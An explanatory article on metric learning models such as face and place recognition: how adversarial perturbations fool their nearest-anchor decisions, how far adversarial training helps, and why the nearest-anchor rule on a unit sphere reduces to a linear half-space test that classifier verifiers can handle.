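# Adversarial attacks on metric learning models, and whether verification methods for classifiers apply to them

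## What is a metric learning model, and what does it mean to verify one?

A metric learning model, or embedding model, is a neural network that turns an input such as a photograph into a point in space. Training places inputs of the same class close together and inputs of different classes far apart. To recognise a new input, a system looks for the stored points nearest to it. Face recognition, image search and phishing detection all use these models. Like other neural networks, they are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which an attacker changes an input slightly to move its point far enough for the system to attach the wrong label. For ordinary image classifiers, researchers have built tools that can prove that no harmful change of a stated size exists. Most of these tools are designed for networks that end in a list of class scores, whereas a metric learning model ends in a comparison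 of distances.

### From photo to name

Suppose an employee walks up to a camera at a company's front door. Software first has to find the face in the picture. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) ran a face detector over each image, drew a tight box around the face and resized the contents to between 96 and 224 pixels a side. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2021) also located five facial points and used them to produce a standardised crop of 112 × 112 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, such a crop is a list of 37,632 numbers, which is the input x.

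The network boils x down to a much shorter list, 128 numbers in FaceNet and 512 in ArcFace. The raw output is the representation z, and the system then divides it by its own length:

z̄ = z / ‖z‖₂

Here ‖z‖₂ is the Euclidean length of z. The embedding z̄ always has length 1, so every face lies on a unit sphere. This normalization discards the length of z. *SphereFace Revived* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) points out that this length carries some information, for example about image quality, though whether it helps recognition is an open question.

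The anchors lie on the same sphere, with one or more for each known person. An anchor o is the embedding of an earlier photo, or the average of several such embeddings, scaled back to length 1. Together, the anchors make up the gallery. The system finds the anchor closest to z̄ and reports the name attached to it. Wang, Jha and Dvijotham (2023) use this description of a metric learning model in *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification* when they ask how to verify one.

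As a two-dimensional example, let z = (3, 4), which has length 5, so z̄ = (0.6, 0.8). Ana's anchor is (0, 1) and Ben's is (1, 0). The squared distance from z̄ to Ana's anchor is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4, and to Ben's it is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8, so the door matches z to Ana. On a unit sphere, the squared distance between two points equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. A short distance, a small angle and a high cosine similarity are therefore equivalent, and papers use them interchangeably.

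### Why not an ordinary classifier?

A classifier could also do this job, as long as everyone at the door was in the training data. It has one output per class, and the set of classes is fixed during training, so each new hire would require a new output and more training.

*SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) calls this the closed-set case. In the open-set case, which the paper considers closer to practice, the people at test time usually do not appear in the training data, so the network must have learned a useful notion of distance. In the paper's ideal model, the largest distance within any class is smaller than the smallest distance between classes. Nearest-neighbour classification with such a model would never mislabel a person who had an anchor. This ideal is hard to reach for faces because photos of one person vary a great deal and different people can look alike.

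The argument predates modern face recognition systems and is not specific to faces. Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun, in *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*, proposed learning a distance for problems with very many categories that are unknown at training time and have only a few examples each. Shops have the same problem, and *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026) recommends embeddings over classification where the set of items is large and keeps changing. A phishing detector can also store the appearance of well-known login pages and compare a suspicious page with them, so covering a newly imitated brand requires storing only one more reference. In their definitions, Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, separate the reference set that supplies the labels from the data that trained the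 network.

### How training arranges the sphere

Training adjusts the network to make a number, the loss, as small as possible. Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, defined the contrastive loss on pairs of inputs:

L = (1 − Y) · ½D² + Y · ½ max(0, m − D)²

D is the distance between the two outputs, Y is 0 if the inputs belong together and 1 if they do not, and m is a positive margin. The loss for a matching pair increases with D, while a non-matching pair adds to the loss only when D is less than m. Without the non-matching term, the network could reach a loss of zero by mapping every input to the same point, without learning to tell inputs apart.

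FaceNet uses triplets. Each one contains a base example x, another photo x⁺ of the same person, and a photo x⁻ of somebody else. (Papers usually call the base example the "anchor". It has nothing to do with the anchors in a gallery.) Writing f(x) for the embedding of x, the triplet loss is

L = max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² − ‖f(x) − f(x⁻)‖² + α)

summed over triplets, and Schroff and colleagues set the margin α to 0.2. The loss reaches zero once the stranger's squared distance exceeds the matching photo's by at least α. Only the difference counts, so one person's photos may stay spread out, which Schroff and colleagues saw as an advantage over pulling them all to one point. The trouble lies in choosing triplets. Most already satisfy the condition and teach the network nothing, while the very hardest strangers can make training collapse early on. Schroff and colleagues therefore suggest "semi-hard"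 strangers, who are further away than the matching photo but still inside the margin.

A third approach avoids the choosing by training the network as a classifier after all, on a sphere. Each training person j gets a learnable vector wⱼ of length 1, and the model assigns the probability

p(j | x) = exp(s cos θⱼ) / Σₖ exp(s cos θₖ)

where θⱼ is the angle between z̄ and wⱼ, and s is a scaling factor. Training pushes up the probability of the right person. This is the formula of *NormFace* as Kim, Parviainen and colleagues (2023), in *Inspecting class hierarchies in classification-based metric learning models*, write it. Its relatives change a single term, the cosine for the correct person, and leave the others alone:

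| Method | Term for the correct person |
|---|---|
| NormFace | cos θ |
| SphereFace | cos(mθ), adjusted so that it keeps falling at large angles |
| CosFace | cos θ − m |
| ArcFace | cos(θ + m) |

All the changes make training photos harder to classify correctly. With two people in the training set, NormFace classifies a photo of the first correctly when θ₁ < θ₂. ArcFace requires θ₁ + m < θ₂, so the network has to move the photo's embedding closer to w₁. Deng and colleagues use m = 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) describes margin-based softmax losses as a dominant approach, and *Sparsity-Inducing Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2026) still names ArcFace as a widely used baseline for faces and voices.

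After training, Deng and colleagues discard the final layer, which holds one vector wⱼ for each identity in the training set (about 500,000 in their largest), and keep only the network that produces the embedding. Enrolling a new person then takes a photo and one pass through that network, about 15 milliseconds for their larger model, without changing any of the network's weights.

### Two ways to decide

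The door camera used the nearest-anchor rule, which gives an input the label of the closest anchor. Because this rule always produces a name, it identifies a stranger as the employee she most resembles.

The threshold rule accepts a match only if the similarity to an anchor reaches a fixed value. This is enough for a passport gate, which compares the traveller with one stored photo and answers yes or no. Schroff and colleagues illustrate the rule with squared distances, which range from 0 (identical) to 4 (opposite points of the sphere). A cut-off of 1.1, equivalent to a cosine of 0.45 or an angle of about 63 degrees, correctly separates all the example pairs in their figure.

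A search through a whole gallery can combine the nearest-anchor rule with the threshold rule. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a US government evaluation of commercial algorithms, calls a search with the threshold at zero "investigation", which returns a ranked list of candidates, and a search with a threshold above zero "identification". The threshold is meant to detect people who are not in the gallery. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) studies how to tell whether a person is in the gallery, which is usually done with a cut-off on the similarity score. A proof about one rule does not necessarily cover the other, because the nearest-anchor rule compares anchors with each other, while the threshold rule checks one anchor against a fixed cut-off.

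### What a proof would be about

In face recognition, "verification" means checking whether two photos show the same person, but in computer science it means proving that a program behaves as it should. Below, "verification" always means proof, and "one-to-one matching" means the photo comparison.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the idea of proving programs correct to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a small program computes factorials. Nobody can prove a face recogniser correct in quite the same way, because there is no mathematical definition of what a particular person looks like. But people can define narrower properties. The most studied is robustness, which requires that small changes to the input do not change the output.

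Making "small" precise takes a norm and a radius. The perturbation ball around an input x₀ contains every input within distance ε of it:

B(x₀, ε) = {x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε}

Under the ℓ∞ norm, distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. Under the ℓ₂ norm, it is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A radius is meaningful only with its norm, because the same change can have very different sizes under the two. On a 112 × 112 colour crop with values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 allows each value to change by about 2.5 of the usual 255 brightness steps. Changing all 37,632 values by that much gives an ℓ₂ distance of about 1.94.

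An adversarial example is an input inside the ball on which the model's decision is wrong. Definitions of "wrong" differ slightly. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, compare the decision with the true label, while Wang and colleagues compare it with the model's own answer on the unchanged input. The two definitions agree whenever the model is right on the unchanged input. If the system has already mistaken a photo of Ana for Ben, a proof under the second definition guarantees only that it makes the same mistake throughout the ball. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

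A certificate is a guarantee that the decision cannot change anywhere in the ball, and the largest radius for which a method can give that guarantee is the certified radius. Failed attacks are no substitute, since a better attack may come along next year. The tool that issues certificates is a verifier, and two properties describe how far to trust it:

- A sound verifier never certifies a ball that contains an adversarial example. Some methods relax this to a probability, such as 99.9%.
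- A complete verifier certifies every ball that contains none. When it refuses, an adversarial example really exists.

An incomplete verifier also fails to certify some safe balls. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes completeness as ruling out false alarms and soundness as ruling out missed violations. Soundness makes a certificate worth having, while incompleteness is a nuisance, sometimes a large one. Wang and colleagues tested a small, normally trained network on 200 handwritten digits that it classified correctly, using an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5. A standard attack succeeded on 62 of them, and their sound but incomplete verifier certified 70. Neither the attack nor the verifier determined whether the remaining 68 were safe.

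Researchers accept this because exact answers take a lot of computation. For networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, Li and colleagues describe complete verification as NP-complete, and the complete methods in their survey can take time exponential in the size of the network.

### The standard question for a classifier

A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and chooses the highest. Suppose it chooses class j on the unchanged input. For every other class k, a verifier then looks at the worst case over the ball:

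Mₖ = minimum of fⱼ(x) − fₖ(x), over all x in B(x₀, ε)

where fⱼ(x) is the logit of class j. If Mₖ is above 0 for every k, class j stays on top throughout the ball and the decision is certified. Ten classes require nine such minimisations.

A complete verifier finds each minimum exactly. An incomplete verifier solves an easier problem, called a relaxation, to get a lower bound on the minimum. If the bound is 0.3, the margin is positive and the proof for that class is done. If it is −0.2, the true minimum could still be positive, but the verifier has to return "not verified".

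The last layer of the classifier adds very little to the difficulty. Each logit is a weighted sum of the entries of z plus a constant, fⱼ(x) = wⱼ·z + bⱼ, so the margin between two classes is

(wⱼ − wₖ)·z + (bⱼ − bₖ)

which is linear in z. The hard part is working out which values z can take as x moves around the ball, and that part is the business of the earlier layers.

A metric learning model can have the same earlier layers as a classifier, but its last step compares distances instead of logits. The model divides z by its length, which is a nonlinear operation, and then measures distances to anchors that the operator may have enrolled recently. Wang and colleagues remark that these two steps look particularly difficult for many existing verifiers, which track sets of possible values through the network layer by layer.

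## How easily are these models fooled, and does adversarial training help?

The last two steps of a metric learning model, dividing z by its length and measuring a distance, seem difficult for verifiers but are easy to attack. Both are smooth, so anyone who has the network's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the distance to any anchor. Outsiders attacking a deployed face system rarely have the weights, but a proof has to hold against attackers who do. Against such attackers, models with ordinary training lose nearly all their accuracy on most datasets. Adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked inputs, restores some of that accuracy but usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs.

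### Following the gradient of a distance

Write d(x, x₁) for the Euclidean distance between the embeddings f(x) and f(x₁). Panum and colleagues build their attack on the gradient of this distance with respect to x:

∇ₓ d(x, x₁) = (f(x) − f(x₁))ᵀ J(x) / d(x, x₁)

The difference f(x) − f(x₁), divided by its length, is a vector of length 1 pointing from the embedding of x₁ to the embedding of x. The Jacobian, J(x), is a table of how much each entry of the embedding changes per unit of change in each input value. For a 112 × 112 face crop and ArcFace's 512-number embedding, it would have 512 rows and 37,632 columns. Backpropagation, the same algorithm that trains the network, computes the product of the vector and the Jacobian without building the full table. The result is one number per input value, which is positive if raising that value moves the embedding of x away from that of x₁ and negative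 if it moves it closer.

The attack works even if each of these numbers is tiny, because there are so many of them. Suppose every value in the face crop has a gradient of magnitude 0.001. Changing each value by 0.01 in the direction that helps the attack then shifts the distance by about 37,632 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.38, provided the network is nearly linear over that range. In the door example, the photo was 0.63 from Ana's anchor, and it stops being identified as Ana at 0.77, where Ben's anchor is equally close.

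Networks are not quite linear, so attackers take several small steps and recompute the gradient each time. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

1. Start at the original input or at a random point in the perturbation ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and take a small step along it. For an ℓ∞ ball, attackers usually keep only the gradient's sign, so every value moves by the same amount.
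3. If the new point lies outside the ball, replace it with the closest point inside. Then go back to step 2.

The random start is necessary if x₁ is the original photo, because the formula divides by the distance, which would otherwise be zero at the beginning.

*Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) shows the effect of PGD on an image classifier with a two-dimensional map of its second-to-last layer. In an undefended network, attacked photos of trucks that the classifier mistook for birds landed in the middle of the real birds. They were well past the boundary between the two classes, which makes them hard to detect as outliers.

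### What to aim for

The simplest untargeted attack pushes the input's embedding as far as possible from its original position. The attacker doesn't need to know what is in the gallery. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) uses this attack to test image retrieval. Panum and colleagues instead push the input away from its nearest neighbour of the same class.

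Both objectives can miss. A photo that moves away from one of Ana's anchors may end up next to another, and a long move across the sphere may lead to an empty region where Ana is still the closest person. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, therefore attack the ranking itself. In visual place recognition, a robot or car works out where it is by finding the most similar photos in a database of known locations. Their attack increases

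(distance to the nearest correct photo) − (distance to the nearest wrong photo)

and it has succeeded once no correct photo comes first. They leave out the usual cut-off at zero, max(0, ·), for a reason that is easy to overlook. With the cut-off, the objective is flat wherever the model is confidently right, so the gradient is zero and the attack never gets going on exactly those photos. The model would look robust because nobody had attacked it.

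For targeted attacks, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, write the desired order as a list of inequalities. To bring a chosen item c to the top of the results for an altered query q′, they minimise

Σₓ max(0, d(q′, c) − d(q′, x))

over the items x in the database. Each term reaches zero once c is at least as close as x, so a sum of zero means that nothing beats c. They can add further terms that hold the other top results in place, since a shopper who searches with a photo of a lamp would notice a page of toasters. They also attack from the other side, where a seller alters a product photo so that it rises in other people's searches. In the language of galleries, the seller changes an anchor and leaves the query alone.

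### Why comparing distances offers no protection

Classifying by distance can withstand attack better than classifying by class scores, but not reliably. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) tested an ordinarily trained network that chose the class with the nearest centre. On small images in ten classes, it kept high accuracy under a PGD-type attack that made the accuracy of a network with a standard final layer collapse. That test used vectors of any length, whereas metric learning models normalise both the features and the class centres. Wang points out that this gives the nearest-centre rule the same form as a standard final layer. The argument for extra robustness therefore no longer applies. Even without normalisation, the benefit was inconsistent. Adding a plain distance rule to an already robust network raised accuracy under attack by 4.6 points on a dataset with 100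 classes, but lowered it by 3.2 points on ImageNet, which has 1,000.

The layers below a metric learning model's last layer usually come from a classifier, so they are just as sensitive as a classifier's. Panum and colleagues, for example, start from ResNet50, a common image network already trained to classify ImageNet, and replace only its last layer.

The training loss does not make up for this either, because it applies only to the photos in the sampled pairs or triplets. It does not constrain where the network embeds the other images in the perturbation balls around those photos. Panum and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial dataset of two classes whose averages differ by 0.5 in each of 150,528 input values. Changes of 0.01 per value, a fiftieth of that gap, moved the embeddings of an ordinarily trained model much further than those of an adversarially trained one.

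### The 2021 baseline

For their main experiments, Panum and colleagues trained ResNet50 to produce 128-number embeddings on the unit sphere, with either the contrastive or the triplet loss. They used four datasets:

- CUB200-2011, with 11,788 photos of 200 species of birds
- CARS196, with 16,185 photos of 196 models of cars
- SOP, with 120,053 photos of 22,634 products from eBay
- VisualPhish, with 10,558 screenshots of real and fake websites for 146 brands

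On the first three, they trained on half of the classes and tested on the other half, so every test class was new to the model. They measured R@1, the share of inputs whose nearest neighbour has the right label. They attacked the models using PGD with five steps, each two fifths of the radius long, which is enough to cross the whole ball from any starting point.

At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps, R@1 for the triplet model on birds fell from 59.3% to 4.0%. On products, the contrastive model fell from 71.8% to 0.7%. Both models for cars fell to around 1%, about what guessing among 98 classes would give. Only the website models did somewhat better, at 35.7% (contrastive) and 20.8% (triplet), and Panum and colleagues suspect this is related to the data.

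These figures are upper limits on the models' robustness, and the paper's results show that the attack missed some adversarial examples. Panum and colleagues also ran the attack with an ℓ₂ radius of 4. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.01 gives an ℓ₂ distance of 3.88, so the ℓ₂ ball contains the entire ℓ∞ ball. A perfect attack would do at least as much damage in the larger ball. Yet the contrastive model for birds kept 8.6% under the ℓ₂ attack and only 3.9% under the ℓ∞ attack, so at least 4.7% of the test photos had adversarial examples that the ℓ₂ attack failed to find.

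Mao and colleagues report that an adversarially trained classifier for small images became less accurate as the attack used more computation. Its accuracy was 49.8% against PGD with seven steps, 45.7% with 20 steps, and 45.2% when the attacker could also restart 20 times.

Panum and colleagues also tested VisualPhishNet, an earlier phishing detector that had been trained to withstand attacks. Its R@1 fell from 64.0% to 42.8% under the five-step attack, and they concluded that it was less robust than originally reported. They think the difference may come from the attack method or from their use of a stronger attack.

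### Training on attacked triplets

Adversarial training replaces each training input with the worst one the attacker can find nearby. For a classifier with parameters θ, the goal is

minimise over θ: the average over i of max L(θ, x′, yᵢ), with x′ in B(xᵢ, ε)

Each maximum involves one photo and its label, so the attacks on different photos have nothing to do with each other. In a metric loss they do. The same photo of Ana can be the base example in one triplet and the stranger in another, and a change that increases the loss on the first may reduce it on the second. Panum and colleagues consider three ways of dealing with this:

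- Attack all the training photos at once and maximise the total loss. This is the most literal translation, but every step of training would require attacking the entire dataset.
- Attack each pair or triplet separately, and change only one of its members.
- Train on the normal loss plus a penalty, λ · max d(x′, xᵢ), for the furthest that an attacker can move the embedding of xᵢ.

They set the first aside because it requires too much computation. In the experiments, they attack only one member of each pair or triplet, the positive, which is the other photo of the same class. This does not change the distance to the negative, the photo from a different class, which can make training unstable when it is very small. To save time, the attack during training takes only one step from a random start.

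Zhou, Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training, carried over directly from classifiers, makes ranking models collapse. The triplet loss shows how this can happen. If the attack is so strong that photos of different people always end up closer together than photos of the same person, every triplet has a loss above the margin α. The network can then lower the loss to exactly α by mapping all inputs to a single point, which makes both distances zero but leaves the model useless.

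Their first remedy was to train on inputs whose embeddings an attack had moved as far as possible, which helped moderately. In the second, the attack pulls the positive and the negative towards each other, and the network learns to separate them again. This improved on the first remedy by 60% to 540% on their own robustness score, depending on the dataset. So attacking the negative does not always make training collapse, although Panum and colleagues had good reason to be careful.

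For Panum and colleagues, training on attacked positives gave these results, all in per cent R@1 and with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01:

| Dataset and loss | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, contrastive | 59.1 | 3.9 | 58.2 | 20.3 |
| Birds, triplet | 59.3 | 4.0 | 53.4 | 16.9 |
| Cars, contrastive | 74.0 | 1.4 | 72.1 | 35.7 |
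| Cars, triplet | 74.0 | 0.7 | 71.9 | 36.2 |
| Products, contrastive | 71.8 | 0.7 | 66.7 | 53.6 |
| Products, triplet | 69.6 | 0.2 | 64.0 | 39.3 |
| Websites, contrastive | 78.2 | 35.7 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| Websites, triplet | 81.9 | 20.8 | 79.1 | 54.7 |

(The paper's text once gives the 53.6 for products as 56.3, but the table and two other passages have 53.6.)

Adversarial training clearly helps, though it lowers scores on clean inputs by one to six points. The abstract's "5-76 fold increases" sounds more dramatic than it should, because the 76 comes from dividing 53.6 by 0.7. Clean accuracy is a better baseline. Under attack, the contrastive model keeps about four fifths of its clean R@1 on products, but only about a third on birds.

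These numbers are upper limits too. Panum and colleagues found that a product model trained for the ℓ₂ radius scored 63.2% under the Carlini-Wagner attack but 51.6% under PGD. They warn that their settings for the Carlini-Wagner attack may have been poor, but a team that had run only that attack would have overstated the model's robustness by more than eleven points.

### Robustness in the layer that gets thrown away

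Many metric learning models, including ArcFace, discard their final layer after training. In *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) suspected that this also removes some of the model's robustness. They trained a classifier adversarially, froze everything except the final layer, and retrained that layer on clean images. Clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 88.1%, but accuracy under PGD dropped from 54.0% to 50.8%, so about three points of robustness had depended on the original final layer.

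Their application is person re-identification, which finds the same pedestrian in footage from different cameras. The system compares only embeddings, so they also aim the training attack at the distances between them. The attack moves a photo's embedding away from those of the same person and towards those of the most distant person. They also train with artificial photos of people who appear rarely in the data, softened labels for attacked photos, and steps that simulate unfamiliar people.

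On Market-1501, a standard dataset, an undefended model ranked the right person first for 92.0% of queries. Under the strongest of three attacks, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, this fell to 0.17%. A model trained with the new defence scored 88.2% on clean photos and 55.2% under the same attack. One earlier defence, published in 2020, scored 0.36% under that attack, barely better than no defence, and the best earlier one scored 24.9%.

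The new method's additions account for only about three points of the rise from 24.9% to 55.2%. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues took the figures for the earlier defences from another paper. When they ran plain adversarial training on distances in their own set-up, without the additions, it scored 52.3%. The reported results are also the best of three runs. Adversarial training through the classification loss scored 47.9%, so aiming the attack at distances accounts for another four or five points.

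Robustness also transfers poorly to other datasets. A defended model trained on Market-1501 and tested on DukeMTMC scored 34.7% on clean photos and 12.9% under attack. This matters for metric learning in particular, because its main advantage is that it works for people who were not in the training data.

### When the attacker controls both points

At the door, the attacker can change the photo but not Ana's anchor. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (Ke, 2025) considers systems that have no anchors and sort a set of unlabelled inputs into clusters. An attacker may then be able to change both inputs in any comparison, moving each towards or away from the other.

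Ke's defence trains several networks together. It splits the training data into one part per network and trains each network on all parts but one, so that they do not all learn the same weaknesses. The adversarial examples used in training are generated by attacking the whole group. At the end, the networks vote. On CUB200, under a ten-step attack at 8/255, R@1 was 7.2% for an undefended model, 18.0% after normal adversarial training, and 24.0% for the group. Clean R@1 was around 53% for all three.

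The gain in clustering, the paper's subject, is smaller. Ke measures clustering quality with normalised mutual information, which is 100 if the clusters match the true classes perfectly. The undefended model scored 60.0 on clean inputs and 31.0 under attack. The score under attack rose to 35.5 with adversarial training and to 38.0 with the group.

There is also some doubt about how strong Ke's attack was. Ke chose voting over averaging partly because an attacker can compute gradients through an average but not through a vote. The missing gradient makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them. In the group's favour, each of its networks also beat the other defences on its own. However, Ke reports that accuracy sometimes rose when the attack got more steps or a larger radius, and attributes this to randomness. Accuracy should never rise under an attack that finds the worst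 case, since every larger ball contains the smaller ones.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decision Boundaries*, attack both sides of one-to-one matching. Their main target is MarkMatch, which compares two marks on ballots to determine whether the same person made them. They train a second network to produce the perturbations instead of running PGD on each pair. Training this network requires access to MarkMatch's weights, but afterwards it can alter any image in a single pass, without those weights or the other image in the pair.

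Under attack, MarkMatch's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 38.6%, which is below chance. The average cosine similarity of matching pairs dropped from about 0.70 to −0.17, while that of non-matching pairs rose from 0.04 to 0.23, so marks from different people scored as more similar, on average, than marks from the same person. The accuracy of three signature-checking systems fell from between 97% and 100% to between 32% and 50%. Randomly transforming the images before comparing them raised accuracy on attacked ballot marks only from 36.3% to 48.0%.

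Zhao and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that such systems have "fundamentally different adversarial vulnerabilities" from classifiers. The second network learns to push one similarity score in the wrong direction, which PGD on a distance also does. They compare it with PGD guided by an image-generating model (66.0% accuracy left), with an attack that estimates gradients from queries (91.9%), and with examples made for a different model (73.6%). They do not report results for plain PGD on the same score, which is the obvious comparison. The perturbations are also fairly large. Their ℓ₂ limit of 2.5 on a 51 × 51 colour image is about seven brightness steps per value, with a maximum of 16, compared with two and a half for Panum and colleagues.

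The experiment shows that perturbing both sides of a comparison can reverse the order of similarities. A proof for a system like MarkMatch would have to cover every combination of the two perturbations.

### Larger networks, stronger attacks

The models in most of these experiments are small by current standards, but two recent place recognition models built on DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision network, were also easily fooled. Kira and colleagues tested these models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, on four benchmarks. On clean photos, their R@1 averages 84.2% and 87.9%, respectively. A 20-step attack on the ranking reduced SuperVLAD's R@1 to 0.0% on all four benchmarks and BoQ's to at most 0.2%. The attack used an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, which is a single brightness step and well under half the radius that Panum and colleagues used.

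Adversarial training helps here too, but the price is higher than in 2021. Kira and colleagues compare a plain version with their own, which adds a penalty for moving the attacked photo's embedding away from where the original model put the clean photo. (This penalty, not a gallery, is what "anchored" refers to in their title.) The averages for SuperVLAD over the four benchmarks, in per cent R@1 and with a 100-step attack, are:

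| Training | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain adversarial training | 61.7 | 46.4 | 32.0 |
| With the penalty | 71.9 | 46.1 | 22.8 |

With the penalty, accuracy is about ten points higher on clean photos but about nine points lower under the stronger attack. Which version is better depends on how often the operator expects attacks and how strong they will be. The results also vary widely between datasets. On Pitts30k, a set of city photos, the version with the penalty loses only 1.6 points on clean photos and keeps 50.1% at 4/255. On Nordland, where the same places appear in different seasons, it loses 17 points and keeps 3.7%.

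This evaluation is much more careful than the one from 2021, which used a five-step attack. For the version of SuperVLAD with the penalty, Kira and colleagues increased the attack from 100 steps to 500 on one benchmark, and separately ran it with three restarts. Neither change affected R@1. Accuracy never rose as the radius increased, and it fell to zero at about 32/255, as expected when the attacker can change the image almost at will.

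### When an attack fails

Checks like these look for gradient masking, in which a model resists attack because its gradients mislead the attacker, even though adversarial examples exist. Wang encountered this while building a defence that used a network's own predictions to shift the class centres. An early version seemed robust only because choosing a single predicted class broke the gradient. Adversarial examples made by attacking the underlying classifier defeated it.

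*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist for avoiding such mistakes, which recommends adapting attacks to the defence, using several different kinds, and making sure that each has converged. AutoAttack, a popular package, bundles four attacks for this purpose, including one that needs no gradients. Two of the four use losses defined on class scores, which an embedding does not have, so metric learning researchers have to adapt them. Kira and colleagues adapted one, but they did not try a gradient-free attack or one transferred from another model. They describe the robustness they report as empirical rather than certified.

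A perfect score on the checklist would cover only the attacks that people have thought of. The defence from 2020 that ended up at 0.36% and the phishing detector that turned out weaker than reported both had encouraging initial results. Breaking a published defence used to take an expert's time, and *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) now measures how well language models can do it on their own.

A certificate has to show that no point in the ball fools the model, while an attack tests only a few of those points. On a 112 × 112 colour crop with a radius of one brightness step, nearly every value can be one step darker, unchanged, or one step brighter. That makes about 10^17,955 different images, of which an attack with 500 steps tries about 500.

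## Why is choosing the nearest anchor on a sphere the same as a half-space test?

Computing the distance from an embedding to an anchor requires dividing by ‖z‖ and summing squares, but the nearest-anchor rule depends only on which of two distances is smaller. If all the anchors have length 1, the division and the squares drop out of that comparison, leaving an expression that is linear in z, like the margin between two classes in an ordinary classifier.

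### Two distances and a subtraction

Let o be the anchor closest to the unchanged input and õ any other anchor, and assume for now that each person has only one. The label stays the same as long as, for every õ,

‖z̄ − õ‖² − ‖z̄ − o‖² > 0

Distances are never negative, so comparing their squares gives the same answer as comparing the distances themselves. Multiplying out the squares gives

‖z̄ − õ‖² = ‖z̄‖² − 2 õ·z̄ + ‖õ‖²

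‖z̄ − o‖² = ‖z̄‖² − 2 o·z̄ + ‖o‖²

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one removes ‖z̄‖²:

‖z̄ − õ‖² − ‖z̄ − o‖² = 2(o − õ)·z̄ + ‖õ‖² − ‖o‖²

Both anchors have length 1, so the last two terms cancel as well:

‖z̄ − õ‖² − ‖z̄ − o‖² = 2(o − õ)·z̄

Finally, z̄ is z divided by the positive number ‖z‖, and multiplying by a positive number cannot change a sign. The label therefore stays the same as long as

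(o − õ)·z > 0

for every rival anchor õ. This is the half-space condition, and it does not contain the normalised vector at all. In the door example, z was (3, 4), Ana's anchor (0, 1) and Ben's (1, 0). The difference between the anchors is (−1, 1), and its product with z is −3 + 4 = 1, so the photo matches Ana.

Wang and colleagues, who gave this derivation, check whether (o − õ)·z can become negative. Requiring it to stay above zero is slightly safer, because a value of exactly zero is a tie, and the label then depends on how the software breaks ties. The strict inequality also handles z = 0, which can't be normalised without dividing by zero. The product there is 0, so the test fails and the verifier does not certify the ball.

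The sign of (o − õ)·z reliably shows which anchor is nearer, but its size is not a reliable measure of how much nearer. In the door example the value is 1, while the squared distances differ by only 0.4, because converting the value to that difference means multiplying by 2 and dividing by ‖z‖ = 5. A photo with a longer z in the same direction would have a larger value without being any closer to Ana.

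### One plane for each rival

The points where (o − õ)·z = 0 form a plane through the origin, at right angles to the line between the two anchors. With 512 numbers per embedding, this plane has 511 dimensions. The plane divides the space into two half-spaces, and z passes the test if it lies in the one that contains o. Equivalently, the angle between z and o − õ must be less than 90 degrees.

Normalisation does not affect the half-space test. Dividing z by its length moves it along the ray from the origin through z, and that ray never crosses a plane through the origin.

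In a gallery of 1,000 people with one anchor each, every person has 999 half-spaces, and a person's region is the set of points that lie in all of them. This region is a cone, meaning that if it contains z, it also contains every positive multiple of z. With only Ana and Ben in the gallery, Ana's region is everything above the diagonal z₂ = z₁. Adding Cem at (−1, 0) also requires z₁ + z₂ > 0, which leaves Ana a 90-degree wedge around her anchor.

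A verifier can check the rivals one at a time. Part of the plane between Ana and Ben may lie where Cem is closer than either of them, and crossing the plane there does not change the match from Ana to Ben. But on the way to such a point, Cem must already have become closer than Ana, so the test against Cem finds a closer boundary point. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) proves that the smallest distance from these two-class tests is the distance to the decision boundary for any continuous classifier with a unique top class on the unchanged input.

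### A classifier without biases

A classifier with a linear last layer has the margin (wⱼ − wₖ)·z + (bⱼ − bₖ) between classes j and k. If each weight row w is an anchor and every bias b is zero, the margin becomes (o − õ)·z, where o and õ are the anchors for the two classes. So a metric learning model makes the same decisions as a classifier with the same earlier layers and this last layer.

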